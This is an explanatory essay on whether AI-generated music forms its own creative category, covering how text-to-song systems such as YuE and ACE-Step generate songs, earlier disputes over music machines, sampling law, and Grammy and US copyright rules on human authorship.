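# AI music as its own creative category: the case made at the first AI Music Awards, and the case against

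## How an AI song is made, and what it could mean to call it a category of its own

AI music is any song in which generative AI made part or all of the music, the words or the voice. On 13 November 2026, the Sonic Intelligence Academy (SIQA), a company that runs charts and a registry for such songs, held the first AI Music Awards in Los Angeles. *New awards show celebrates AI music and its creators* (Richwine and Ross, 2026) reports that presenters and winners argued there that AI music belongs to a new genre, one that takes real artistry and hours of prompting, or writing and rewriting instructions to the software. The main prizes went to Xania Monet, a performer whose voice and image come from generative software. Monet's creator, Telisha "Nikki" Jones, said she wrote all the lyrics and then set them to music with AI. The presenters and winners were claiming both that these songs belong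 together and that the people who make them are artists. Judging either claim requires knowing what the software does and what it leaves for a person to do.

### From lyric to sound file

A text-to-song system turns a written description and a set of lyrics into a finished recording with vocals. Suno and Udio sell the best-known systems, but neither company has published its design (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, 2026). The public details come from open systems, namely YuE and ACE-Step, both from 2025, and their 2026 successors, YuE2 and ACE-Step 1.5. These are a fair guide to what Suno's software can do, but they don't prove that it works the same way. In listening tests reported in *YuE2* (2026), experts split almost evenly between YuE2 and Suno v5 (40.4 to 39.9 per cent, the rest ties) when software had picked YuE2's best output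 from eight candidates. They preferred the newer Suno v6 to YuE2 by 59.3 to 31.6 per cent.

Raw audio is too long for a model to work on directly. Three minutes of stereo sound at 48,000 samples a second contain more than 17 million numbers. Developers therefore first train an encoder, which turns sound into a much shorter sequence, and a decoder, which turns the sequence back into sound. The generative model works only with the short sequence.

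In YuE the sequence consists of tokens, whole numbers that each point to an entry in a fixed table. *YuE* (2025) describes an encoder that cuts a recording into 50 frames a second and represents each frame with eight tokens, each from a table of 1,024 entries. The encoder finds the entry nearest to the frame, subtracts it, finds the entry nearest to what remains, and repeats this until it has eight tokens. The remainder after stage q is r_q = r_(q−1) − c_q, where r₀ is the frame and c_q is the nearest entry at that stage. The first token captures most of what a listener would recognise, including melody and words, and the other seven add acoustic detail. The tokens take up 4,000 bits a second, compared with 256,000 for the same 16 kHz recording at 16 bits a sample.

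ACE-Step 1.5 uses latents, which are lists of real numbers not drawn from a fixed table. *ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder that produces 25 lists for each second of audio. Each list has 64 numbers and represents 1,920 samples of stereo sound, so a three-minute song shrinks to 4,500 lists.

Training then links the sequences to text. YuE's developers gathered about 650,000 hours of recordings from the internet, used another AI model to tag them by genre, instrument and mood, and ended up with usable lyrics for about a tenth. A phrase such as "gospel choir" affects the output because the training data included recordings with similar tags.

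YuE generates a song one token at a time, as a chatbot's language model generates text. It models the probability of a whole sequence as a product, p(x₁, …, x_T) = ∏ p(x_t | x₁, …, x_(t−1)), and draws each token from a distribution that depends on the tokens before it. The lyrics and style tags come first, so every draw depends on them. Because the draws are random, the same prompt gives a different song each time. To strengthen the prompt's effect, YuE scores each candidate token with the prompt (ℓ_c) and without it (ℓ_u), then combines the scores as ℓ_u + s(ℓ_c − ℓ_u). Setting s above 1 gives extra weight to tokens the prompt makes more likely. YuE's developers chose 1.5 for the opening section and 1.2 after that.

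Two problems made songs harder to generate than speech. When a single token represented both the singing and the band, the band drowned out the words, most of all in metal, so YuE predicts a vocal token and an accompaniment token for every frame. The system also followed the lyrics less closely as a song went on, starting at around 3,000 tokens, or a minute of music at most, and past 6,000 it stopped following them altogether. To fix this, the developers cut songs into sections, 14 on average, and put each section's label and words directly before its audio. A second, smaller model fills in the seven finer tokens, the decoder produces sound, and a last network raises its sampling rate from 16 to 44.1 kHz.

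ACE-Step 1.5 makes a song with a planner and a renderer. The planner is a language model that writes the tempo, key, duration and structure. If the user types only a phrase, the planner can also write the lyrics and the full style description. The renderer is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until music remains. *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026) describes how a user's material reaches the renderer through a style caption, the lyrics and, if the user supplies one, a reference recording that sets the timbre.

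YuE2 gives the mathematics of flow matching, a common form of this method. The developers mix a clean latent z₀ with noise ε to get z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε, where t is between 0 and 1, and train a network to predict the direction ε − z₀. To generate a song, the system starts from pure noise at t = 1 and moves against the predicted direction until t = 0, updating the whole song at each step. ACE-Step 1.5 needs only four to eight steps and makes a four-minute track in about a second on a data-centre chip.

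YuE2 also generates a written score from the prompt before it produces sound. *Music Circuit* (2026) divides the process into score planning, music tokens and acoustic rendering. The score, in a text notation called ABC, sets down melody, chords, key, metre, tempo and sections. The system generates the score (s) and tokens (c) from the prompt (y), then the latents (z) from all three: p(s, c, z | y) = p(s, c | y) · p(z | y, s, c). Experts compared songs from the same model with and without score planning, and preferred the planned songs by 49.3 to 34.6 per cent.

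The same systems can change a song after generating it. To regenerate one passage, ACE-Step 1.5 takes the existing song's latents and a mask marking the frames to remake, and the new frames have to fit the old ones around them. According to its product documentation, Udio generates about 30 seconds at a time and lets users extend a song in steps of the same length. With YuE2, a user can rewrite a few bars of the score and have the song rendered again. In tests, the new recordings matched 84 per cent of the changed pitches exactly and kept 90 to 94 per cent of the unedited melody and harmony. Suno's *Introducing v6* (2026) advertises similar edits in plain language, such as giving a chorus to a gospel choir, changing a single word of the lyric, or putting the vocals of one song over the drums of another.

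### Where a person decides

A songwriter who works as Jones does starts from a finished lyric. She writes the words before any software runs, and she decides where the chorus falls and which lines repeat by marking the sections in the text she submits. The words are the part of the finished song that reaches the listener closest to how she wrote it, apart from slips in the singing. Automatic transcripts of Suno v6 songs differed from the supplied lyrics in about 8 per cent of speech sounds, and some of that difference will be transcription error.

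The creator next writes a prompt giving the genre, instruments, type of voice and mood. A prompt such as "slow soul ballad, piano, female voice" fixes the pace and the kind of sound but very little of the melody. YuE2 scored 4.7 out of 5 on an automatic check of whether songs had the requested properties. For each of 192 prompts, its developers also generated two musical scores from identical lyrics and style text and rendered both as audio. On a scale where 1 means identical, the melody of a score and its own recording agreed at 0.95, but a score and the recording of the other score agreed at 0.22. The two versions shared a key about 30 per cent of the time and came within 8 per cent of each other's tempo about 68 per cent of the time.

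That leaves choosing among takes as the main way to get a particular tune from a plain text prompt. Commercial services usually return two songs per request, and creators can repeat the request as often as their subscription allows. Much of the "hours of prompting" must go into this. Picking from eight candidates instead of two raised YuE2's average on SongBench, an automatic quality score, from 6.73 to 6.96. But software did the picking, partly by SongBench score, so some of the gain comes from selecting on the same measure used to report it. Takes differ enough for selection to matter, but the published figures don't show whether a person with a good ear selects better than a program.

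Edits give the person more specific control. *The Last Train*, a song that YuE2's developers documented step by step, began as Mandarin pop and ended as English jazz. A researcher told a language model what to change, the language model rewrote the score, style text or lyrics, and YuE2 rendered the result. The record covers nine selected steps and fourteen versions, with changes to harmony and phrasing and a saxophone interlude built around "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". The researcher chose the final version by listening, and worked much as a producer does with session players, but never had to write or play a note.

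If the system can output stems, the separate tracks for voice and individual instruments, the songwriter can then mix the song in ordinary audio software, rebalancing the tracks, cutting a verse or singing over the generated vocal. From here on, her work is the same as any other producer's. Before releasing the song, she chooses a title and artwork and decides whether to mention AI and whether to appear under her own name or, as Jones did, present the songs through an invented singer.

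She could have skipped nearly all of this. A user who types one line and publishes the first result has made AI music too.

### Composition, recording and the range of human input

Copyright law treats a song as two things that people can own separately. The composition is the music and words, and the recording is the particular sounds captured. A cover version is a new recording of an existing composition. Dolly Parton wrote "I Will Always Love You" and recorded it in the 1970s. Whitney Houston's 1992 recording had a different owner, but the composition was still Parton's.

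Most text-to-song systems produce tune and sound together, so the two are hard to tell apart. Nobody writes the melody down, and it exists only as something one could transcribe from the audio. YuE2 is an exception, and shows that software can separate tune from sound. Its developers transcribed 948 existing works, had the system render each in new styles, and tested the results with programs that identify cover versions. When YuE2 had the full score, the better program's first guess was another performance of the right work 71 per cent of the time. When it had the same lyrics but no score, the figure was 0.3 per cent. This is an engineering distinction and does not settle who owns the tune or the sound.

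The two halves do make it easier to lay out how much a person can contribute.

| Way of working | Composition | Recording |
|---|---|---|
| One-line prompt, first result released | Software supplies words and music | Software supplies all of it |
| Own lyrics and a style prompt | Person writes the words, software the music | Software supplies all of it |
| Own lyrics, many takes, edits by section | Person writes the words, then selects and revises the music | Software supplies the sounds, person edits and mixes |
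| Own lyrics and a sung or written melody as input | Person writes words and tune, software may add the arrangement | Software supplies most or all of it |
| Human performance with one generated part | Person writes nearly everything | People play and sing, software adds a part |

ACE-Step 1.5 covers most of this range by itself, since it can build a full arrangement around a single motif or add one instrument to a finished track. Many of the nominees in Los Angeles placed themselves somewhere in the middle, telling Reuters that they had stories to tell but lacked some of the skills to put them to music. AI music includes both the first and last rows of the table, so a general claim such as "it takes hours of work" is true of only some songs. A listener with only the sound file may also be unable to tell which row a song came from.

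### Four meanings of "category"

Speakers at the Los Angeles ceremony, which had its own prizes, used the word "genre" to argue that creators deserve recognition as artists. This combines several claims that need different evidence.

A genre is a group of songs with a shared sound and a shared audience, like bluegrass or drill. AI music would qualify if AI songs had features of sound in common that other songs mostly lack, and if listeners sought them out because they were AI songs. A machine can start a genre, as the Roland TB-303 bass synthesizer did when it gave acid house its sound. But the TB-303 had one unmistakable sound, while developers build text-to-song systems to imitate every style. The captions behind ACE-Step 1.5 cover more than 2,000 styles. The awards also followed existing genres. One prize was for best AI hip-hop song, and Lawrence (2026), in *Xania Monet Wins Four at the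 First AI Music Awards*, lists others for best AI R&B song and best AI R&B artist. If AI music were itself a genre, an AI R&B song would belong to two genres at once, which is possible but suggests that "AI" and "R&B" classify songs in different ways.

An art form, or medium, is a group of works with shared means and shared standards of judgement. Photography is the usual example. Photographs have no common style, yet people who know the medium judge them by framing, timing and printing, not brushwork. This sense suits the case made in Los Angeles better than "genre" does. Evidence of skill specific to the means would support that case. Such skill would show if experienced creators got better results than beginners from the same system and the same brief, as judged by listeners who do not know who made what, and if practitioners agreed to some extent on what counts as doing it well. Hours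 spent are weaker evidence, because they measure effort, which does not require skill.

An award or chart class needs much less. An organisation can create one by writing an eligibility rule, as the Academy Awards did for animated features. The practical questions are whether there are enough entries for a contest, whether the organisers can check who qualifies, and whether the separate class makes comparison fairer or just keeps some entrants out of the main one. Such a class can work without any common sound, so its existence is no evidence that a genre exists. The same is true of the charts and labels that music organisations set up for AI songs during 2026.

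A kind of work is its own legal class if the law attaches different rights or duties to it. Compositions and recordings are already separate classes. In the United States, for example, AM and FM radio stations have long paid songwriters, but not performers, for airplay. The evidence for a legal class comes from statutes, court rulings and copyright office decisions. The law could also set AI music apart in order to protect it less.

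### Walton on why the category matters

The philosopher Kendall Walton argued in "Categories of Art" (1970) that whether a work strikes us as violent or serene, graceful or clumsy, depends on the category in which we perceive it. This is the standard argument against the objection that a new category wouldn't change the songs, because they sound the same whatever people call them.

Walton sorts a work's features by their relation to a category. A feature is standard if lacking it would tend to disqualify the work from the category, variable if it makes no difference to membership, and contra-standard if having it would tend to disqualify the work. For paintings, flatness is standard, the particular colours and shapes are variable, and an object sticking out of the canvas is contra-standard. Viewers largely look past standard features, so they don't take a marble bust to depict a pale man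 cut off at the chest. Expression comes mainly from the variable features, and contra-standard ones tend to shock.

Walton's best-known illustration is an imaginary society that has no painting but does have an art form called guernicas. Every guernica has the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*, but they differ in relief: some roll, some are jagged. These people would see Picasso's canvas as a guernica that happens to be perfectly flat. They would hardly notice the figures that look violent to us, because every guernica has them, but the flatness would stand out. Walton suggests that the picture might strike them as cold, lifeless or restful. Piano music offers a real example. A piano note starts to fade as soon as the hammer strikes, but a passage can still sound lyrical because we hear it as piano music and judge its sustained tones against what a piano can do.

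The same effect can easily occur with AI songs. Suppose a voice holds a high note for twenty seconds. If we hear it as human singing, the note sounds like a feat, because lungs limit how long a singer can hold it. Generated vocals have no such limit, so the same note just sounds long when we hear it as one of them. Similarly, a cracked, breathy delivery may sound vulnerable in a human song but like a chosen setting in an AI song. If Walton is right, people who hear AI music as its own category will hear different qualities in it, and some songs will sound worse as a result.

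Some categories are more correct for a work than others, though. Walton gives four considerations that count towards perceiving a work in a given category: it has many of the category's standard features and few contra-standard ones; it comes off better when perceived that way; its maker intended or expected it to be perceived that way; and the society it came from recognised the category. He does not treat the second as sufficient by itself, because with enough ingenuity one could invent a category in which almost any dull work looked like a masterpiece. The same objection applies to anyone who wants a separate category for AI songs mainly because the songs would fare better in it.

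The considerations support different conclusions about AI music. A typical generated R&B song has nearly all the standard features of R&B, which favours hearing it simply as R&B. Creators' intentions vary. The winners in Los Angeles want their audience to know they used AI, while someone who releases generated songs without saying so wants them to pass as ordinary recordings. Social recognition is the consideration that campaigners can influence. For Walton, a society recognises a category when its members know such works, think membership worth mentioning and present the works together. Charts, registries and award ceremonies present AI works together, so they help to bring about the recognition that campaigners want. A category does not have to be recognised before a work in it is made. Walton thinks it correct to hear Arnold Schoenberg's earliest twelve-tone pieces as twelve-tone music,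 though no such category existed when Schoenberg wrote them.

A greater difficulty is that Walton's categories are ones whose members a person can recognise by perception alone. "Etching" does not qualify, because it means a print made by a certain process, but "apparent etching", a print with the look of etched lines, does. Walton adds that process can still matter to which category is correct, since having come from an etched plate is a reason to see a print as an apparent etching. "AI music", like "etching", describes how a work was made. A matching perceptual category would need a sound that people could learn to hear in generated music, as they learn to see an etched line. If listeners cannot tell AI songs from other songs by ear, no such category exists, and a label can change what people believe about a song without giving them anything new to hear in it.

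## 1906 to 2022: earlier music machines and the complaint that they were not real music

GioVanni Watson and Lana Hout, hosts of the Los Angeles ceremony, opened it by replying to people who say AI songs are not music. According to Lawrence, they told the audience that "the synthesizer, the drum machine, Auto-Tune" had each met the complaint that it "wasn't real music". The argument is that if critics were wrong about those machines, they may well be wrong about text-to-song systems, and AI music could in time earn respect as an art form, or even a genre.

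People who objected to earlier music machines rarely objected only to the quality of the music. They also expected to lose work, and some complained that companies were making money from their music without paying for it. They were right about jobs and payment more often than about taste.

### Sousa and mechanical music

The best-known early attack came from the bandleader and composer John Philip Sousa. In *The Menace of Mechanical Music* (1906), he called the phonograph and the player piano, which plays itself from a roll of perforated paper, a substitute for "human skill, intelligence, and soul". People still composed the music and performed it for phonograph recordings, but families no longer needed to learn an instrument to have music at home. Sousa expected children to stop practising, amateurs to disappear and teachers to lose their living.

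Sousa also had a financial motive, which he admitted. In 1906, a composer earned nothing when a company sold a roll or record of his march. *John Philip Sousa and "The Menace of Mechanical Music"* (Warfield, 2009) describes the article as part of a campaign for a new copyright law. Sousa's business depended on amateurs, who bought his sheet music and then bought tickets to hear his band. At hearings in Congress that June, a representative of the American Graphophone Company pointed out that the Sousa Band recorded for the talking-machine companies. The band had released several hundred cylinders and discs by 1905. Sousa answered that he took no personal part in the recordings.

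In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that a piano roll was not a copy of the composition under existing law. Congress changed the law in 1909, giving composers control over the first recording of a work. After that, anyone could record it by paying two cents per copy. Sousa had won the argument about payment, and his view of the machines improved. When a magazine brought him together with Thomas Edison in 1923, he said that the talking machine had done more than anything else to promote good taste in music.

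He gave no figures for lost pupils or teachers, and many journalists at the time doubted that home music was declining. Neither machine started a genre in Sousa's day, but both later became instruments. From the late 1940s, the composer Conlon Nancarrow punched piano rolls by hand with rhythms too complicated for a pianist to play. In the 1970s, DJs in the Bronx used two turntables to repeat the drum passages of funk records, and hip-hop grew from that.

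### Recorded sound in the cinema

Cinema musicians had more to lose than Sousa did. About 22,000 of them played for silent films in the United States in 1926, according to *Music History* (2010), an article in Allegro, the New York musicians' union magazine. Sound films, which spread after 1927, came with recorded music. Sound equipment cost a cinema $9,000 to $15,000, while a 15-piece orchestra could cost nearly $50,000 a year.

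The best count of the losses comes from the American Federation of Musicians. Its working members paid 2 per cent of their income into a defence fund, so the union's treasurer knew how many theatre players had jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) used his report, which gave 19,780 in 1928–29, 13,860 the next year and 9,795 the year after, a fall of about half in two years. The Depression began in the same period and must account for some of the loss, but the pattern points to sound films. Cinemas that showed only films had employed between one and seven players each, and let them go when they installed sound. The grandest theatres, which also put on concerts and stage shows, kept orchestras of 50 to 75.

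Recording created little work to replace this. The American Federation of Musicians says in its own history that about 22,000 jobs were lost and fewer than 200 gained. The figure for losses looks too high for 1931, when nearly 10,000 theatre musicians were still paying the tax. As for the gain, the Auckland Star's *Talkie Victims* (1930) reported that 400 studio musicians in New York and Hollywood were supplying the music for sound films and records across the country. In Britain, Musicians' Union membership fell from around 20,000 to under 7,000, according to the historians Martin Cloonan and John Williamson in Scottish Left Review's *Music lessons for the movement?*. Union figures in Izod's *Screen Tests* show that 70 musicians in Scotland were out of work in September 1929 and nearly 500 a year later.

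Other people benefited from the change. A sound projector usually needed two licensed operators, while a silent one had needed a man and a boy, and the big cinema chains claimed that they had hired more projectionists than the industry had lost musicians. The Bureau noted that none of the new projectionists had been pit musicians. Songwriters prospered too. George and Ira Gershwin signed a $100,000 contract with the Fox studio in 1929, according to *The Birth of the Talkies*.

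The musicians' union fought back with strikes and then with advertising. St Louis players won seven weeks' full pay in 1927 without playing, but strikes elsewhere did not stop the dismissals. TIME's *Weber v. Robots* describes an advertisement that ran in some 600 newspapers. It showed a robot tearing at a harp while a muse wept and a dog howled, with the question "Is the substitution for real music a success?" Cinema attendance rose from 50 million a week in 1926 to 90 million in 1930, so the public evidently thought the substitution was a success. The union had a stronger case about jobs, but it campaigned on quality, which audiences could judge for themselves.

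With sound film, similar orchestras played similar music, but they recorded it once for the whole country. The technology created no new instrument and, at first, no new genre. This is an awkward precedent for the argument made in Los Angeles, because the public accepted the machine completely and the musicians were still right to fear it.

### Synthesizers, drum machines and Auto-Tune

A synthesizer generates sound electronically, often by producing a simple wave and filtering it. One keyboard player could use it to roughly replace a string section, though the player still chose the notes and pressed the keys. When the American singer Barry Manilow toured Britain in January 1982, he used synthesizers in place of several orchestral players. Duxson (2022) reports in *The UK Musicians Union tried to ban synths 40 years ago today* that a meeting of the Musicians' Union's Central London Branch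 voted for a ban on 23 May 1982. The motion, quoted in MusicRadar's *The union passed a motion to ban the use of synths*, covered electronic devices "capable of recreating the sounds of conventional musical instruments". The branch worried most about theatre orchestras in London's West End.

The motion never became union policy. MusicRadar writes that the union's executive committee passed its own ban later that year, while Duxson describes a more nuanced resolution. MusicRadar found no sign that anyone enforced a ban. Cloonan and Williamson think the union was often wrongly accused of trying to ban new technology. After it lost its fight against sound film, it usually bargained instead. For more than fifty years, "needletime" agreements limited how many records British broadcasters could play, on the theory that every hour of records meant less work for live players. The agreements ended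 after a competition inquiry in 1988 found them a restraint of trade.

Critics also called the synthesizer unreal. The Christian Science Monitor's *Synthesizers* reported in 1983 that some people thought its sounds artificial and no match for acoustic instruments, while supporters called it an instrument in its own right. The supporters won. Synth-pop was already in the charts, and British synthesizer players who resented the motion had set up their own Union of Sound Synthesists. Cloonan observes in a separate article that the Musicians' Union repeatedly had to decide who counted as a musician. It admitted DJs in 1997. Nobody seems to have counted how many jobs were lost to synthesizers.

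Drum machines were part of the same dispute. Four Four's *On this day in 1982 the music industry tried to ban synthesisers* (2026) says that supporters of the motion feared for session musicians and drummers. A drum machine does the physical playing and keeps time, while its user decides where each hit falls or chooses a preset rhythm. Some drummers lost sessions, though again there seems to be no count of how many, and some moved into other work. Jimmy Bralower, who played drums on Kurtis Blow's 1980 rap hit "The Breaks", became one of New York's busiest drum-machine programmers.

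The Roland TR-808, released the same year, sounded so little like a drum kit that many professionals dismissed it. Roland stopped making it within a few years. Second-hand machines became cheap, and producers used the booming bass drum and brittle handclap for their own sake, first in electro and hip-hop and then in house and techno. The 808 helped create genres because it failed to imitate a drum kit, much as the TB-303 failed to imitate a bass guitar. Text-to-song systems imitate far better, but a genre might still grow out of their faults if musicians came to like a particular fault and listeners could hear it.

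Auto-Tune, which Antares released in 1997, is software that corrects a singer's pitch. It measures the frequency of the voice, finds the nearest note in a chosen scale and shifts the sound towards it. If a singer aiming for the A at 440 Hz lands on 430 Hz, the software raises the pitch by 2.3 per cent. The user can set how fast the correction happens. Few listeners notice a slow correction, but at the fastest setting the natural slide between notes becomes an abrupt step, which gives the robotic effect on Cher's "Believe" (1998).

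With Auto-Tune, the singer still supplies the words, the timing, the tone and most of the expression, and the software only corrects the pitch. It probably did more to save studio time than to eliminate jobs. It still drew contempt, most famously in Jay-Z's "D.O.A. (Death of Auto-Tune)" in 2009. By then the rapper and singer T-Pain had built a career on the effect, and it has since spread through rap, R&B and pop as a vocal style rather than becoming its own genre.

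### Computer composition, 1957 to 2022

The hosts' list omitted computer composition, which resembles AI music more closely than anything they included. In 1957 Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson, both trained as chemists, completed the *Illiac Suite*, a string quartet composed with the University of Illinois's ILLIAC computer. For much of the piece, the computer generated random numbers that stood for notes, tested each against rules such as those of Renaissance counterpoint, and discarded the ones that broke them. The last movement used probability tables in which the choice of one interval could depend on the one before. YuE draws its tokens in a similar way, but on a much larger scale. Hiller and Isaacson wrote the rules and arranged the results, which four musicians played.

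A small field followed, with its own annual conference from 1974. The composer David Cope wrote a program that analysed scores by composers such as Bach and recombined their patterns into new pieces. At a 1997 concert at the University of Oregon, an audience heard a piece by Bach, one by Cope's program and one by Steve Larson, a music theorist who taught there. They mistook the program's piece for the Bach and Larson's for the program's. Programs had therefore been learning from existing music for decades by the time Suno appeared, although Cope's worked from scores and Bach's music was out of copyright.

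Neural networks became the main tool after 2016, the year Google started its Magenta research project on machine-made art and music. On the album *PROTO* (2019), Holly Herndon sang with a network trained on her voice and those of her ensemble. In 2020 a Dutch broadcaster held an AI Song Contest with 13 teams. OpenAI trained Jukebox, released the same year, on 1.2 million songs. It could sing lyrics in the style of a named artist, but took about nine hours to make one minute of music. Most people making AI music were composers, researchers or programmers, and they valued an interesting process as well as a good result. They had shared methods and their own audience, which is enough for an art form. Their music had no single sound that would have made it a genre, and little of it reached a mass audience.

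### How far the comparison goes

The hosts are right that early contempt for a music technology is a poor predictor of how people will later regard it. Sousa changed his mind, cinema audiences never shared the union's low opinion of recorded music, and sounds that musicians once called artificial are now ordinary. But their list leaves out machines that did not last. The player piano, one of Sousa's two targets, had almost vanished from the shops by the early 1930s, after radio and better phonographs arrived. Critics' dislike of AI music is therefore weak evidence either way about whether it will succeed.

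A more serious objection is that each earlier machine took over only one part of making music. A synthesizer needs someone to choose the notes, and Auto-Tune needs a singer. None of the three machines on the hosts' list could turn a sentence into a finished song with melody, accompaniment and vocals. The nearest commercial forerunner is probably Band-in-a-Box, a program from 1990 that writes bass, drum and piano parts after the user types in chords and picks a style. Songwriters and students found it useful, but they still had to supply the melody.

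How much this matters depends on how someone uses the newer systems. A songwriter who sings her own tune into one and asks for an arrangement is doing something close to what Band-in-a-Box users did. A person who types one line and publishes the result is not doing what a synthesizer player or drum programmer did. Telisha Jones, who writes the words and leaves the music to Suno, falls somewhere between the two. The history of the synthesizer supports her claim to be an artist only to the extent that her choices determine what people hear.

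Critics also object that the older machines did not learn from other people's recordings. The makers of the Mellotron, a 1960s keyboard that played tapes of real instruments, and the Linn LM-1, a 1980 drum machine with digital recordings of real drums, recorded players for the purpose. Orchestras still take this kind of work, and a MusicRadar writer who watched one in Berlin recording a software library heard no complaints from the players. Text-to-song systems, however, generally learned from records that people had made for listeners. Defenders of AI music have a good reply, which is that hip-hop producers also built new songs out of existing records.

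### Sampling and the courts

A sampler stores recorded sound and lets the user cut it, change its pitch and repeat it. Early rap records such as "Rapper's Delight" (1979) had used studio musicians to replay a groove from another song, but by the late 1980s a producer could copy the groove directly from the record. The sampler replaced the playing, but the producer still had to find a passage, imagine how to use it, and fit it together with others, sometimes dozens in one track. Critics called sampling theft or a substitute for musicianship. It became a central technique of hip-hop, which already existed, and made the sampler an instrument. Sampling clearly reduced the need for a studio band on some records, but reliable figures are lacking.

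The law treated it less kindly. In *Grand Upright Music v. Warner Bros. Records* (1991), the owner of Gilbert O'Sullivan's "Alone Again (Naturally)" sued over a sample on an album by the rapper Biz Markie. His side had asked for permission and released the album without getting it. The judge began his opinion with the commandment "Thou shalt not steal", barred further sales and referred the matter to federal prosecutors. He did not discuss fair use, the defence that allows some unlicensed copying. Record companies took fright anyway, and began to clear samples before release. Biz Markie called his next album *All Samples Cleared!*

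*Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films* (2005) concerned two seconds of guitar from a Funkadelic record, which the rap group N.W.A had lowered in pitch and looped in the background of a song. A federal appeals court held that with recordings, unlike compositions, no sample is too small to infringe, and told musicians to "get a license or do not sample". It added that they were free to replay the riff in a studio, because copyright in a recording covers the sounds themselves, not imitations. In 2016 another appeals court rejected the rule on tiny samples, in a case about a fraction of a second of brass on Madonna's "Vogue". By then licensing was normal practice. A producer usually needs two licences for a recognisable sample, one for the composition and one for the recording. Kembrew McLeod and Peter DiCola estimated in *Creative License* (2011) that Public Enemy's densely sampled *Fear of a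 Black Planet* (1990) would have lost money on every copy if the group had cleared all its samples at later prices. Many producers began using just one or two prominent samples, or hired musicians to replay the part.

Sampling shows that people can make respected art out of other people's recordings, but not that they can do so without paying. Owners of recordings can cite it to argue that payment is required. Sampling is also only partly comparable to what a text-to-song system does. A sample comes from a particular record, which a listener can often recognise and whose owner can set a price for its use. But a generated song may contain no identifiable piece of any recording, even though developers copied a great many to train the system. That copying is the subject of the lawsuits that began in June 2024.

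Licensing did not necessarily help the people who had played the sampled music. License fees go to whoever owns the composition and the recording, and a session player usually owns neither. Gregory Coleman played the drum break on the Winstons' "Amen, Brother" (1969). Producers have since used the break in thousands of tracks, and several styles of British dance music developed around it. Coleman died in 2006 without receiving any royalties for the break.

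## 2023 to 2026: how much of a song a person must make to count as its author

In April 2023 an anonymous producer known as Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song that used computer-made imitations of Drake's and The Weeknd's voices without their consent. The song spread fast, and Universal Music Group soon got streaming services to remove it, according to The Fader's *Drake/The Weeknd deepfake song “Heart on My Sleeve” submitted to Grammys* (2023). That September Ghostwriter entered it for two Grammys, Song of the Year and best rap song. Both awards go to a song's writers, not its performers (Salon, 2023). Harvey Mason Jr., head of the Recording Academy, which runs the Grammys, called the song "absolutely eligible" because a person had written it.

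He took that back within days. XXL quotes him explaining that neither the label nor the artists had cleared the vocals on "Heart on My Sleeve", and that the song was not commercially available. He still accepted that a human had written it.

The Academy and the US Copyright Office have both had to decide how much of a song a person must make to count as its author. Both divide a song into parts and ask who made each part. The Academy's answer determines whether AI music gets its own award class, and the Office's bears on whether it is a separate legal class. Neither has created such a class so far.

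### The Grammy rule

The Academy adopted its rule on AI in June 2023, three months before Ghostwriter's entry. Only human creators can win, and a work with no human authorship is ineligible in every category. A work with some AI material can compete if the human part is meaningful and more than *de minimis*, which the Academy defines as "so minor as to merit disregard". The human part must also be relevant to the category, so a person must have contributed to the music or lyrics for a songwriting award, or to the performance for a performance award. Nobody can be nominated for the AI material itself. Mason told Variety at the time, in remarks that MyJoyOnline reprinted, that there would be no award for "someone who just prompted AI".

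The Academy treats samples similarly. A song built on a sample can win a songwriting award, but the writers of the sampled music don't share the award. A track with samples can enter a performance category only if the performance is new.

The Recording Academy's *69th Grammy Awards Rules & Guidelines* (2026), which govern the 2027 awards, keep the AI rule. They also let the Academy request more information from whoever submitted an entry and disqualify the entry if it lacks relevant human authorship. We Rave You's *Recording Academy Addresses AI Concerns in Its New Guidelines* (2026) criticizes the Academy for setting no technical or numerical standard for the human share, which may leave artists unsure whether their work qualifies. The criticism is fair, but a percentage would be hard to apply because nobody could say what fraction of a song its chorus melody represents.

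In June 2026 the Recording Academy added five categories, none of them for AI music. *Changes Reflect Annual Member-Driven Process And Today's Growing Music Ecosystem* (2026) lists them as Best Asian Pop Music Performance, Best R&B Collaboration or Duo/Group Performance, Best Traditional Pop Vocal Performance, Best Traditional Folk Album and Best Latin Song. The Academy defines these categories by style, language and type of performance. It defines an older award, Best Remixed Recording, by method, so its structure would allow an AI award. But the remix award honours a person for altering an existing recording, and voters can compare the remix with the original. Voters hearing a generated song have no such original to show them what its creator did.

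### Thaler v. Perlmutter: a work with no human author

The simplest US copyright case came first. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" and named his software, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal court agreed in 2023. In March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the refusal. It concluded from the wording of the Copyright Act that authors must be human, since the Act generally makes a copyright last for the author's life plus 70 years and passes certain rights to the author's widow, widower or children.

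On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal, as *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reports. A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, and Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) points out that the Court could still take up human authorship in another case. Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* suggests that the refusal in effect applies the ruling nationwide. That goes too far as a statement of law, but it is nearly right in practice because the same Copyright Office examines applications from the whole country.

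The ruling in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* has little bearing on most AI music. Thaler had given up the argument that he was the author, so the judges never decided how much a person must contribute to count as one. Someone who types one line into Suno could claim a larger contribution than Thaler did.

### What the Copyright Office says about prompts

The U.S. Copyright Office addressed how much a person must contribute to count as an author in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), after receiving more than 10,000 comments, about half of them on this subject. It concluded that existing law was adequate and that prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them the authors of the result, at least with the systems then in general use.

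Copyright protects expression, meaning particular words, notes or lines, but not ideas, and the Office regards a prompt as a set of ideas. Thousands of different songs would fit "slow soul ballad, piano, female voice", and the system determines which one the user hears. The same prompt can also produce a different result each time. The Office's examples are mostly pictures, but YuE2's mismatched pairs of melodies suggest the argument applies to music at least as well.

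The objection to calling the user the author has to be that the user did not decide the expression, whether or not the software could produce it twice. The U.S. Copyright Office acknowledges that some systems accept a seed, a number that fixes the random starting point, and that the same seed and prompt then give nearly identical images. A song made that way would be repeatable, but its maker still wouldn't know the tune before hearing it.

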